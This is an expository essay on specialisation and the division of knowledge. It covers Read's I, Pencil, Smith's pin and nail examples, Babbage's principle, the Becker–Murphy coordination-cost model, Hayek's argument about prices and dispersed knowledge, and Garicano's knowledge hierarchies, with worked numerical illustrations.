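# Specialisation and the division of knowledge: does advanced technology need narrow experts?

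## What does it mean to say that advanced technology depends on narrow experts?

Economists have long held that a modern economy uses far more knowledge than any one of its members has. On this view, an advanced society depends on many people who each know a small part of the work, and on the firms, markets and other arrangements that join the parts. The best-known popular statement of the idea is *I, Pencil* (1958), a short essay by Leonard E. Read, founder of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation.

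Read writes as if an ordinary pencil were telling its family history. The wood is cedar from northern California and Oregon, cut into slats at a mill in San Leandro. The graphite comes from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), the clay from Mississippi, and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Read also includes the people who made the loggers' saws and ropes, cooked in the logging camps, poured concrete for the dam that powers the mill, and kept the lighthouses along the shipping route. American factories then made about one and a half billion pencils a year, yet Read argued that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knew how to make one. Millions of people contributed, but none of them, including the president of the pencil company, supplied more than a tiny part of the know-how.

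Leonard Read's "I, Pencil" counts the coffee picker in Brazil, whose crop the loggers drink, among the people who help make a pencil. Read expected readers to object that this went too far, but he stood by it. The objection matters more than he allowed. Craftsmen made pencils by hand long before there were hydroelectric dams, and one of them might well have known the whole trade from slat to finished pencil. But nobody knows how to make the pencil of 1958 together with everything that went into making it. The amount of knowledge that a good "needs" therefore depends on how far back through its supply chain one counts, and any figure for it means little unless its author says how far.

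Read also argued that because nobody directs the pencil's makers, governments should leave them free. In an afterword that the Foundation printed with Read's essay in 1996, the economist Milton Friedman praised it for illustrating both Adam Smith's invisible hand and Friedrich Hayek's work on dispersed knowledge. But one can accept that the knowledge behind a pencil is scattered among millions of people without accepting that free markets are the best way to combine it.

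### The basic terms

*Division of labour* means splitting the work of making something into tasks that different people do, as when one friend washes the dishes and another dries them. *Division of knowledge* means that different people know different things and no one knows everything that production needs. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, used this term for a problem he thought economists had neglected, and he ranked it "at least as important as" the division of labour. The two friends have almost no division of knowledge, since either could do both jobs. Keeping a car on the road, however, depends on a driver who knows the route, a mechanic who knows the brakes and a refinery engineer who knows how to make the fuel, and none of them could take over from the others tomorrow.

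A *specialist* is a person or AI system with deep skill in a narrow range of tasks or topics, such as a dentist. A *generalist* has usable skill across many tasks or topics, such as a handyman who can hang a door, stop a leaking tap and patch a roof, though perhaps not as well as a joiner, plumber or roofer. The terms are relative. A family dentist is a specialist compared with the handyman, but a generalist compared with a surgeon who operates only on jaws.

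The same contrast applies to whole societies. In *The Atlas of Economic Complexity*, which infers what countries know from what they export, Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues (2011) observe that a hunter-gatherer in the Arctic must know a great deal to survive, but the whole community knows little more than each member does. In a modern society, each person may have no more productive knowledge than the hunter-gatherer, but the total is vastly larger because people know different things.

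*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people acquire by practice or contact and cannot fully write down. The stock example is riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966) states the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, which is to steer towards the side of the lean, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Learning this formula does not help anyone ride, and cyclists who have never heard of it follow it without being able to say what they are doing. Polanyi made the same point about recognising a face in a crowd, and about medical students who spend weeks learning to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

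Hausmann and colleagues say people specialise because of tacit knowledge. Anyone can look up tomorrow's weather in a moment, but learning to repair teeth takes years, and it makes no sense for everybody to do it. If all knowledge were as easy to acquire as a weather forecast, they argue, poor countries would catch up with rich ones very quickly.

### Three claims that writers run together

Discussions of the pencil tend to mix three claims. The *cost claim* is that specialisation makes goods cheaper. The *capacity claim* is that some goods need more knowledge than one person can hold. The *population claim* is that a society with too few people loses its technology. The science writer Matt Ridley makes all three in a few paragraphs of *Collective intelligence*, an essay for the website Edge: trade and specialisation raised living standards, no single person can make a pencil, and the technology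 of Tasmania's isolated people collapsed. Ridley's 2010 talk, described in notes by Zuckerman (2010) in *TED Global*, has the same structure but uses a computer mouse instead of a pencil. Each claim may be true, but they have to be tested with different evidence.

Ridley's talk uses the price of light as evidence that specialisation lowers costs. A candle in 1800 cost six hours' wages, while an hour of reading light now costs a fraction of a second's work. New science and new fuels contributed to that fall, along with any gains from specialisation. A more direct comparison comes from Thomas Thwaites, a London design student who in 2008 bought the cheapest sort of electric toaster, took it apart and tried to make a copy by himself from raw materials he found in Britain. He smelted ore in a furnace he built from hairdryers and a chimney pot. The V&A museum in London, which now owns *The Toaster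 Project*, lists the shop price as £3.94 and Thwaites's direct spending as £1187.54, about three hundred times as much. According to the design magazine Dezeen, the job took nine months, and Thwaites used five materials where an ordinary toaster has about a hundred.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because the factory in China had purpose-built machines, practised workers and enormous volume, and Thwaites had none of these. A fairer test would give everyone the same tools and training. If people who each did a whole job then produced as much per hour as a team that split it, that would count against the cost claim. So would a firm that divided its work more finely and saw unit costs rise because coordination cost (the time, error and conflict involved in joining different people's work) exceeded the savings. The claim could easily hold for the first few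 divisions of a job and fail for later ones.

The capacity claim is bolder. A single person who could make a good from raw materials without anyone else's know-how would refute it for that good. So would evidence that one person could learn all the necessary knowledge in a working lifetime, even if nobody ever had. *I, Pencil* is weakest as evidence here, because Read shows that nobody knows how to make a pencil, while the capacity claim requires that nobody could learn. Perhaps no one alive knows the whole bus timetable of Leeds, but a patient person could learn it. People who can buy a pencil for pennies have no reason to learn how to make one, so the cost claim alone might explain their ignorance.

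A further difficulty with Thwaites's toaster is that it is unclear whether the project fell short for lack of knowledge or lack of time. In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2010) admits to having "cheated quite a lot", including by taking trains and reading Wikipedia, and reports that the heating element melted itself when he plugged the toaster in. In a later comment on the same page, he doubts that anyone could build a smartphone in one lifetime "even with perfect knowledge". If he is right, a lone maker can know everything necessary and still fail for lack of time and help. To support the capacity claim, an experiment would have to show a lone maker failing despite having plenty of time and willing but ignorant helpers. Nine months of one student's work cannot settle what a person could learn in forty years. The case for the capacity claim is much stronger for jet engines or microprocessors,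 because each of several fields that go into them already takes years to learn.

The population claim concerns whole societies over generations. Ridley's example is Tasmania, which the sea separated from the Australian mainland. He argued that its population of about 4,000 was too small to keep up all its skills. In *The Tasmania Effect*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2010) introduced an account of this effect by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. He disclaimed any expertise on the subject, but cautioned that the effect seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. Evidence against the claim would be a small, isolated group that kept demanding crafts alive for many generations, or a pattern in which large, well-connected societies lost such crafts as often as small, isolated ones. A list of vanished tools is not enough to establish the claim, because people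 also drop tools they no longer need.

In practice, one of these claims can be true where another is false. The workers in Adam Smith's pin factory gained a great deal by splitting a job that one of them could probably have learned whole, so the cost claim is true there but the capacity claim is not. Iceland has fewer than half a million people and flies jet aircraft that it could not build. The capacity claim may well be true of jet aircraft, but Iceland's small population is no disadvantage as long as it can trade. A craft that one person can master may still die out. *Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics (LSE), quotes Polanyi's view that an art which nobody practises for a generation is lost for good. Hausmann and colleagues likewise hold that knowledge disappears with the people and organisations that have it unless somebody is using it.

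### The capacity arithmetic

A simple calculation connects the capacity claim to the population claim. Suppose that a technology needs K units of knowledge, that one person can hold k units, and that r different people must hold each unit, so that one death or resignation does not destroy it. Society then has rK unit-copies to store. N people have room for Nk. So Nk must be at least rK, which gives

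N ≥ rK / k.

With K = 1,000,000, k = 10,000 and r = 5, the technology needs at least 5 × 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 500 people. If one person can hold everything, the minimum is r. Hausmann and colleagues use the special case r = 1. They call the knowledge one person can hold a *personbyte*, and point out that a product needing 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people, in one organisation or a network of organisations.

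These inputs are invented. Nobody has measured K or k or agreed on a unit for them, so the 500 illustrates a lower bound and is not an estimate.

The bound is also very loose, because the formula assumes that knowledge can be divided among people in any amounts, whereas real knowledge comes in sets of skills that must be learned together. Hausmann and colleagues observe that a baseball player must be able to catch, field and bat, and that someone who can only catch is no use in the role. Similarly, a society cannot fill someone's spare capacity with a third of dentistry. People also need shared knowledge, such as a language and some idea of what their colleagues do. If that took half of each person's 10,000 units, the minimum in the example would double to 1,000. The population also includes children, trainees and old people, who do not hold a full share of its expertise.

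The formula also doesn't count working hours. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) presents a model for Mars that counts only those. It compares the time the settlers would need to survive with the time they would have, allowing for the time saved when several people share one object. A self-sufficient society has to pass both the formula's test and the working-hours test, so its minimum size is set by whichever requires more people.

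Guesses about the real world are far higher than 500. In 2010 the novelist Charles Stross suggested that maintaining present technology takes between 100 million and one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reprinted the passage. Part of his reasoning, which Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also quotes, was that the supply of experts must be kept up. A niche that needs only 500 experts must still train 20 a year, plus future trainers, which implies a career of about 25 years. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* defends a comfortable figure rather than a minimum. Stross's range is an informed guess, and it is far from 500 mostly because the formula leaves so much out.

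Still, the formula shows three ways to bring the number down, one for each quantity in it.

One way to lower the minimum is to raise k, so that each person covers more. If k doubles to 20,000, the minimum falls from 500 to 250. Better teaching or longer training might raise k. But Hausmann and colleagues point out that the American undergraduate degree has stayed at four years for four centuries while knowledge grew enormously, and that universities responded by offering more kinds of degree. This is evidence about what institutions chose to do, though it does not prove that k cannot rise.

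Another is to store knowledge outside people's heads, which lowers the K they have to carry. Moving half of it into books would again cut the minimum to 250, if readers could use the books without practice. Polanyi's work is the main reason to doubt that they could. He described someone who memorises a driving manual without ever having seen a car. That person still has to sit at the wheel and find out what the words refer to, and learns to drive only as skill replaces the text. Books therefore reduce K by less than the amount of knowledge written in them.

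How much less depends on what "tacit" means. The LSE paper separates a weak reading, on which skilled people do not need to spell out their rules, from a strong one, on which nobody could ever spell them out. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against the strong reading that if a machine can simulate a skill, its program describes how to do it. The paper replies that a machine might reach the same result in a very different way, in which case its program tells us little about the human skill. This dispute hardly matters for the arithmetic, because some know-how can be stored outside people's heads without ever being put into words. Software, for example, now recognises faces after training on examples, though nobody has written out the rule that people use.

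Tools store knowledge too. As Hausmann and colleagues note, a shirt factory that buys cloth benefits from what weavers know without employing any. This lowers K for the factory but not for the world, which still needs weavers or people who can build and repair the machines that replaced them.

The last way is to accept a smaller r. Two holders per unit instead of five would bring the minimum down to 200, but knowledge would be easier to lose. Suppose, to use another invented number, that each holder has a one-in-ten chance of dying or leaving before teaching a successor, independently of the others. With a single holder per unit, society can expect to lose 100,000 of its million units in a generation. With two it loses about 10,000, and with five about 10. Independence is a generous assumption, because five experts who work in the same building can all lose their jobs on the same day, so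 they protect a unit less well than five independent holders would.

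## Why does dividing work pay, and what limits it?

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) by arguing that dividing work makes people far more productive. Economists still use his example of a pin factory, but many disagree with him about where the gain comes from and what limits the division of work.

### Smith's pins and nails

In his first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor* (Econlib), Smith describes how pin-making is divided into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it and others cutting and pointing it. He reported seeing ten men, poor and badly equipped, who could together make twelve pounds of pins in a day, or about 48,000 pins, which is 4,800 each. He thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty pins in a day and might not make one, so dividing the work seemed to multiply output per man by at least 240.

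But Smith compared ten men who knew the trade with one who did not, so his 240-fold gain combines the effects of training and dividing the work. A better comparison is with a trained pin-maker who does every step himself. Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011), in *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, estimate such a worker's output from an old guild test that required a would-be master to make 1,000 pins alone. They guess that this took half a day, which implies 2,000 pins a day and a gain from dividing the work of roughly 2.4 times. The candidate would have worked slowly to make good pins, used older tools and drawn his own wire. These conditions lowered his output for reasons unconnected with the division of labour, so the true gain may have been even smaller, unless the test took longer than half a day.

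Smith probably took his numbers from books. Peaucelle and Guthrie trace the eighteen operations to an article in Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, whose author had studied literature and pieced the text together from other people's reports, and the 4,800 pins to work rates in a French dictionary of crafts that Smith had bought. The French sources describe eight or nine trades rather than eighteen. Some workshops tried to split the slowest operation, fixing the head, by having a child thread the head onto the wire before a woman hammered it. These workshops went back to using one woman, who threaded with her left hand and worked the hammer with her right hand and foot. Peaucelle and Guthrie also conclude that the larger shops at Bourth in Normandy, where 500 pin-makers worked in 70 workshops in 1794, were no more productive than the small ones.

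Timothy Taylor reviews these doubts about the pin factory in Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith and Pin Making* (2022). He quotes the economist John Kay, who defends the example on the grounds that his students needed to understand the division of labour, and hardly any of them needed to know how eighteenth-century France made pins. Taylor is right to have qualms about this defence, because the size of the gain matters. Coordination costs could easily cancel out a 2.4-fold gain, but they would have to be enormous to cancel out a 240-fold one.

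Adam Smith's example of nail-making is better evidence that specialising pays than his pin factory. A blacksmith who had never made nails could turn out two or three hundred bad ones in a day. One who made nails among other things could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could each make over 2,300. The boys and the second blacksmith all knew how to make nails, but the boys made two to three times as many because they made nothing else. Each boy worked his own bellows and forged the whole nail, so the gain came from specialising in one product rather than from dividing up the steps.

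Smith gave three causes for such gains. People who do one thing all day become more dexterous at it. They save the time others lose in switching between kinds of work, as a country weaver does when he also farms and must walk from loom to field. They also invent machines, because someone who thinks about a single operation is likely to find an easier way of doing it.

None of the three advantages is as strong as Smith made it sound. Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who toured workshops to learn how to build his calculating engines, thought the advantage in dexterity fades. He wrote that after three or four years, workers with more varied duties are not far behind those who have only ever done one thing. Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist, objected to the whole argument in a 1973 textbook. According to Fresh Economic Thinking's *Adam Smith's Pin Factory*, she pointed out that one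 worker could do the eighteen operations on eighteen different days and produce just as much per head. This avoids the time lost in switching, at least for work that can wait. But her worker has to learn eighteen operations instead of one, and needs eighteen sets of tools that mostly lie idle. The objection is therefore much stronger for pin-making, which takes little learning, than for surgery.

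Smith illustrated his claim that dividing work leads to inventions with the story of a boy who tied a string to the valve of an early steam engine so that he could go and play. Edwin Cannan, who edited the text on Econlib, called the story largely mythical. The claim is also in tension with Smith's own fear, later in the book, that a life spent on a few simple operations dulls the mind. Smith acknowledged that many machines came from specialist machine-makers, and others from "philosophers", roughly what we would call scientists, who could combine "the powers of the most distant and dissimilar objects". He added that philosophy is itself a trade, divided into branches, and that this division makes each member more expert and increases the total quantity of science. He did not ask whether philosophers who had specialised in this way would still be good at combining distant things.

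### Babbage's principle

Babbage thought Smith had missed the most important reason that dividing work pays. In an 1832 book on manufacturing, he observed that an employer who divides a job into steps can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs, whereas one who gives the whole job to one person must pay for the skill the hardest step needs, even while that person does the easier steps. Babbage later found that an Italian economist, Melchiorre Gioia, had made the same point in 1815.

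Suppose a job takes ten hours, and only two of them need a surgeon. The surgeon costs 100 an hour, and an assistant who can do the other eight hours costs 20 an hour. If the surgeon does everything, the job costs 10 × 100 = 1,000. If they split it, the job costs 2 × 100 + 8 × 20 = 360. Even though neither of them has become faster or learned anything, the split saves 640, and it is worth making as long as passing the patient between them costs less than that.

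Babbage did the same sum for English pins. Ten workers, including four women and two children, together spent about 7.7 hours making a pound of pins and earned just under 13 pence. If the best-paid worker, the man who whitened the pins for six shillings a day, had done every step at the same speed, the wages would have come to 46 pence. Babbage called this three and three-quarter times as much, though his figures give about 3.6. But much of the saving came from the low wages of women and children, who fixed nearly all the heads. The principle assumes that wages reflect skill, but in a nineteenth-century workshop they also reflected whom employers could pay less.

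The same principle works for mental labour. Babbage's example was Gaspard de Prony, whom the French revolutionary government had asked to produce a vast set of mathematical tables. After reading Smith's chapter on pins, Prony decided to produce logarithms in the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people skilled in calculation turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

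Prony's mathematicians could all add, and the surgeon could presumably do the assistant's job. Babbage's principle therefore supports the cost claim but not the capacity claim.

### How large a market a specialist needs

The surgeon's 640 is a saving only if the surgeon has other work to do. If each job needs two hours of surgery, it takes five jobs to fill a ten-hour day. Smith used this kind of reasoning to explain what limits specialisation. In his third chapter, *The Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Econlib), he argued that people can devote themselves to one trade only if they can exchange what they make for everything else they need. The *extent of the market*, meaning the number of people who can trade with one another, therefore limits how finely they can divide their work.

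Adam Smith's best example of how market size limits specialisation is a nailer. At a thousand nails a day for three hundred days, one man makes 300,000 nails a year, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell even one day's output in that time. If a household bought, say, fifty nails a year, he would need 6,000 households within reach. Because customers were so few, the Highland farmer was his own butcher, baker and brewer, and the country carpenter made furniture, wheels and ploughs. A porter could make a living only in a large town.

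Cheap transport widens the market. Smith reckoned that six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as fifty waggons with a hundred men and four hundred horses, in about the same time. He thought this was why trades first multiplied along coasts and navigable rivers.

The limit can also apply within a single trade. Peaucelle and Guthrie describe the French worker who cut pins to length, at 36,000 an hour. Even a large workshop could not keep him busy all day, so he went round several. Farming had a different limit, which Smith noticed too. The same man often ploughed, sowed and reaped because each job came in its own season, and none would have kept him busy all year, however many customers he had.

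### The Becker–Murphy model

The Chicago economists Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that the cost of combining specialists' work usually limits the division of labour long before the size of the market does. This would explain why so many people in large cities have the same specialism, even though, on Smith's account, larger markets allow finer division.

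In their model, making a good takes a very large number of tasks, all of them essential. Output is whatever the slowest task allows, just as 1,000 pin shanks and 600 heads make only 600 pins. All workers start with identical abilities. Each has a fixed amount of time, and divides the time spent on any task between learning it and doing it. What a worker produces on the task is skill multiplied by working time, and

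skill = d · H^γ · (learning time)^θ.

H is general knowledge, the kind people get from schooling. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much general knowledge helps people learn a particular task, θ (theta) measures how much extra learning time raises skill, and d is a constant.

A small example shows how dividing work can raise output even when no one has a special talent. If we leave out the constants and set θ = 1, output on a task is learning hours times working hours. Suppose there are two tasks and two people with twelve hours each. A person working alone gives each task six hours, and does best to spend three learning and three working. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 units of each task, or 9 finished goods, so two people working separately make 18. If each person instead takes one task, learning for six hours and working for six, each produces 6 × 6 = 36 units, and together they finish 36 goods.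 They gain because each has to learn only one task and then has more hours to use what they learned.

In a team of n people who share the tasks equally, each member spends n times as long on each task as a lone worker would. Output per head works out as

B = A · H^γ · n^θ,

where A gathers up the constants. If nothing else mattered, B would rise with every recruit, and the best team would contain everybody in the market, which is Smith's limit.

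But larger teams are harder to run. Members who get a smaller share of the output have more reason to shirk, any one of them can hold up the work to demand better terms, and miscommunication is more likely. Becker and Murphy combine these problems into a coordination cost per member, C(n), which rises with the size of the team. Their team includes everyone whose work goes into the good, whether or not they share an employer, so a company that cuts cloth for a dressmaker is part of the team that makes the dress.

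Net output per head is B − C. A team should grow until one more member would add as much to C as to B. Suppose that B = 10√n and C = n. Adding a member then raises B by about 5/√n and C by 1, so the best team has √n = 5, or 25 members. Each member produces 50, loses 25 to coordination and is left with 25. The table shows what happens when coordination losses halve, or when greater knowledge raises B by a fifth.

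| Case | B | C | Best team | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10√n | n | 25 | 50 − 25 = 25 |
| Coordination cost halves | 10√n | n/2 | 100 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Knowledge rises | 12√n | n | 36 | 72 − 36 = 36 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the gains come from. When coordination gets easier, a team that stayed at 25 members would net 37.5 per head, so half of the improvement comes from dividing the work more finely. When knowledge rises, a team that stayed at 25 would net 35 per head, and growing to 36 members adds only 1. The extra specialisation matters more when the rise in knowledge is larger. With B = 20√n, a team of 25 nets 75 per head, while the best team, with 100 members, nets 100.

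### What the result depends on

Becker and Murphy assume that every task is essential, so specialists in their model need one another. If customers would buy pin heads without pins, a head-maker could work alone, and specialisation would involve very little coordination. Becker and Murphy say that much weaker assumptions would give similar results, which is plausible as long as the tasks still depend on one another to some degree.

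Because the model's workers are identical, the whole gain from dividing work comes from learning. If θ were zero, so that extra learning added nothing to skill, the best team would have one member. Babbage's surgeon and assistant would still gain from splitting their work, because their wages differ to begin with. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons real employers divide work. Becker and Murphy do not deny that people differ from birth, but like Smith, they think the differences that specialisation produces are far more important.

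Their claim that knowledge increases specialisation also depends on the assumption that general and task-specific knowledge are complements. In the formula for skill, general knowledge makes each hour of task-specific learning more productive. This helps specialists most, because they spend the most time learning each task.

General knowledge need not have this effect. Suppose it mostly helped people at tasks they had barely studied, as a good manual does, so that output per head became B = 20 + 8√n. A team of 25 would then produce 60 per head, the same as under 12√n. But the best team would have 16 members instead of 36. Its net output per head would be 52 − 16 = 36, the same as that of the best team under 12√n. So two improvements in knowledge can leave people equally well off, even though one narrows their jobs and the other broadens them.

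Becker and Murphy support their assumption by pointing to the many new specialisms that appeared in medicine and engineering as knowledge in those fields grew. This fits the assumption reasonably well, though markets were also growing over the same period.

The least explained part of the model is the coordination cost C(n), which Becker and Murphy assume rises with n. In *The Demand for Coordination*, Dessein and Santos (2003) examine where this cost comes from. In their model, workers must fit their tasks both to local conditions that only they can see and to everyone else's tasks. If a firm makes everybody follow a fixed plan, it avoids nearly all coordination problems, and very narrow jobs work well. Problems arise when workers have discretion to adapt. Dessein and Santos repeat a story about Kodak, where groups designed the parts of a camera in parallel, improved them without telling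 each other, and found at the end that the parts did not fit together.

On this account, easier communication helps narrow specialists coordinate, but it also makes it worthwhile to give workers more discretion. More discretion means more to coordinate, which broad jobs make easier. The second effect can outweigh the first, so the jump from 25 members to 100 in the table holds only if the team keeps working in the same way. Dessein and Santos cite studies of workplaces that moved towards broader jobs and more teamwork even as markets widened and information technology improved, a shift that neither Smith's theory nor Becker and Murphy's would have predicted.

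### Smith's limit or theirs?

Either market size or coordination cost can limit a team in the same model, depending on how many people are available. In the worked example, the nine inhabitants of an isolated valley would form a team of nine and net 30 − 9 = 21 each. They would do better in a team of 25, but the market is too small. In a city of a million people the best team is still 25, because adding more people would raise coordination costs by more than it raised output. Becker and Murphy accept that Smith's market-size limit may well describe specialists in small towns and the countryside.

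Becker and Murphy have a good argument that the size of the market is not the only limit on specialisation in large cities. If it were, the paediatricians of a big city would each treat a different childhood disease. Most do not, because parents often do not know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Diseases that take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer, do have their own paediatric specialists. Becker and Murphy also ask why Smith's pin factories did not merge and divide their work more finely, since pins were cheap to ship. Perhaps combining the factories would have cost more than it gained, although they concede that the factories may have made pins of different quality.

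Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the division of labour limited by the extent of the market?*, found in French census data that scarce specialist occupations are over-represented in large cities. They take this as support for Smith, whose theory predicts it. But Becker and Murphy had already pointed out that specialists are also easier to coordinate in dense places, which would produce the same pattern. Data from cities therefore do not settle whether market size or coordination limits the division of labour.

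Lawyers tend to specialise more in larger markets, and coordination costs help to determine which of them share a firm. Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, used American census records and found that as the market grows and lawyers specialise, a larger share of them work in firms that specialise in one field. They conclude that the fields a firm covers depend partly on the cost of doing business with other lawyers and partly on clients' wish to buy several services together. The pattern held mainly in fields where lawyers resolve disputes, and much less where they structure deals.

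The two theories also give different histories of economic growth. In Smith's, cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets allow more specialisation, and specialisation leads to new knowledge. Becker and Murphy think that growing knowledge and falling coordination costs mattered far more, and that markets grew partly because people with more to gain from specialising went looking for customers. *How to Promote the Wealth of Nations* (Spence, 2026) describes a series of inventions, beginning with Watt's steam engine, that repeatedly expanded both specialisation and markets. This account fits either theory, because when specialisation and markets grow together, we cannot tell from the historical record alone which was driving the other.

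If coordination is usually the tighter limit, the arrangements that make coordination easier matter a great deal. Becker and Murphy say that trust, enforceable contracts and stable laws do this, and they credit Hayek with seeing that prices also coordinate work between firms. It follows that workers in centrally planned economies should have been less specialised than workers in market economies. Becker and Murphy knew of no systematic evidence on this, but there was plenty of evidence that planned economies had very large firms, which did much of the work themselves that Western companies would have bought from outside.

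## How can people use knowledge that none of them holds whole?

Becker and Murphy took from Friedrich Hayek the idea that prices help coordinate specialists. Hayek developed it in two essays written during a long dispute over whether a government could plan a whole economy.

In a 1937 essay, Hayek objected that economists explained how markets reach a balance by assuming that everybody in them already knows everything relevant, which assumes what economists ought to explain. In his example, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses, while families save up to buy a certain number. If the builders are preparing for 1,000 houses and the families can pay for 600, somebody's plans will fail. Nobody knows all these plans, yet most of the time they roughly fit. Hayek concluded that people need to be right only about the facts they will run into as they carry out their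 own plans. In each field, it is usually enough if some people know the rest between them.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. But production also needs what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty ships, while another knows that a machine is idle or that a firm has spare stock to cover a break in supplies.

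Hayek gave two reasons why a planner cannot gather this knowledge. It goes out of date quickly, because managers adjust to new circumstances every day. And a planner has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. A ministry may know that a county has 400 lorries without knowing that one of them will be driving north empty this afternoon. Unlike tacit knowledge, this fact would be easy for the lorry's owner to write down, but there are millions of such facts and most are useless by the next day.

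### The tin example

Local knowledge is not enough, because the owner of a tin works also has to adjust to what is happening elsewhere. Hayek explained how prices make this possible by imagining that tin becomes scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed.

A few people who know about the change directly bid for more tin or have less to sell, so the price rises. Other users see the higher price and use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so the users of those substitutes economise too. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes of the substitutes and to everything made from any of them, though hardly anyone involved knows what started it.

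In an invented example, tin costs 20 a kilo. A toymaker would switch to another metal if tin cost more than 25, and a canner would switch if it cost more than 40. When the price rises to 30, the toymaker switches and the canner does not, so the tin goes where it is harder to replace. The toymaker needs to know only the price and their own limit, whereas a planner who wanted to order the same switch would need every user's limit, and would need them all again after the next change.

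Hayek claimed that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" without anybody giving an order, though he did not say that the result is perfect.

### The planners' reply

The dispute began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state without markets for machines and materials could not work out which method of production was cheapest. The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known reply in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, published in two parts in 1936 and 1937.

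Under Lange's scheme the state owns the factories, but people choose what to buy and where to work. A planning board announces prices for machines and materials. Factory managers must take these prices as given, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of tin if it runs short and lowers it if tin piles up in warehouses. It can do this by watching the stocks, without having to ask the toymaker about other metals.

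Lange joked that socialists owed Mises a statue for making them see the problem. Hayek cited the joke in 1945 as a sign that the disagreement was no longer mainly political. By then it was also much narrower. Lange's board does not collect everybody's knowledge, so Hayek's argument against a planner who tries to do so does not apply to it, though two other objections remain.

One is about how finely and how fast the board could set prices. Hayek conceded that prices coordinate people less well the more rigid they become, and an official price for "lorries", revised every quarter, would not reflect the empty one going north. The other is about motives. The managers in Lange's scheme have to want to follow the rules and to look for idle machines and half-empty ships. Lange himself thought bureaucracy was the real danger of socialism. Becker and Murphy add that people choose how much specialised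 knowledge to acquire, so an economy that rewards it poorly will have less of it to coordinate.

He returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), where he suggested that a computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second. Somebody would still have to supply the numbers, and it is harder to say whether AI could collect them than whether it could do the arithmetic.

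### What prices leave out

Users of tin sometimes need to know why it has become scarce, though Hayek thought it significant that they do not. If the toymaker has to buy new moulds before switching metals, it matters a great deal whether a strike has closed the mine for a fortnight or the ore has run out. Both could produce the same price today. The prices of contracts for future delivery give some idea of how long other people expect a shortage to last. Trade newspapers do too, but they are a source of ordinary news, not prices.

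Prices also leave out costs that fall on people outside the sale, such as the smoke from a smelter, and they contain little know-how. A high tin price gives the toymaker a reason to switch to another metal but no idea of how to cast it. Hayek wrote in 1937 that knowledge of prices is only a small part of the problem, and that the larger part is knowing how people can obtain and use different goods. To use the new metal, the toymaker has to find somebody who understands casting, and then either learn from them or ask them whenever something goes wrong.

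### Asking someone who knows

When each person in a firm knows only a little, the firm has to decide who should learn what and who should ask whom. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed when the best arrangement is a *knowledge hierarchy*, in which workers solve common problems and pass rare ones up to experts.

The theory treats production as a stream of problems. A worker who meets a problem either knows the solution or does not, and ten workers who do not know how to program a robot are no better at it than one. When the kind of problem is obvious, people can go straight to the right specialist, as a householder with a dead socket calls an electrician. But often it is not obvious. A worker whose machine has stopped may not know whether the fault is electrical or mechanical, and can find out whether a colleague knows the answer only by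 asking.

In that case workers should learn the most common problems. Suppose a worker can fix a rare fault, an expert can fix a common one, and both faults take equally long to learn. If they swapped, neither would have more to learn and the firm could still fix both faults. But the worker would now ask the expert about the rare fault instead of the common one, so the expert would spend less time answering questions.

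The number of workers an expert can serve depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes. In a survey of this research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, write the limit on the expert's time as

1 ≥ h · n · (1 − F).

Here n is the number of workers, F is the share of problems they solve themselves, and h is the share of the expert's working time that one question takes up, over a period in which each worker meets one problem. Suppose that each worker meets one problem a day, that a question takes a tenth of the expert's day, and that workers solve 80% of their problems. Then 50 workers send up 10 questions a day, which fills the expert's day exactly:

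n = 1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50.

If workers could solve 90% of problems instead of 80%, they would ask half as many questions, and one expert could help 100 workers instead of 50. An expert therefore gains from knowledgeable workers, even though the expert could solve every problem that they can.

A firm can handle a moderately rare problem by training every worker to solve it or by paying for an expert's time when it comes up. Cheaper training favours teaching the workers, while cheaper communication favours relying on experts.

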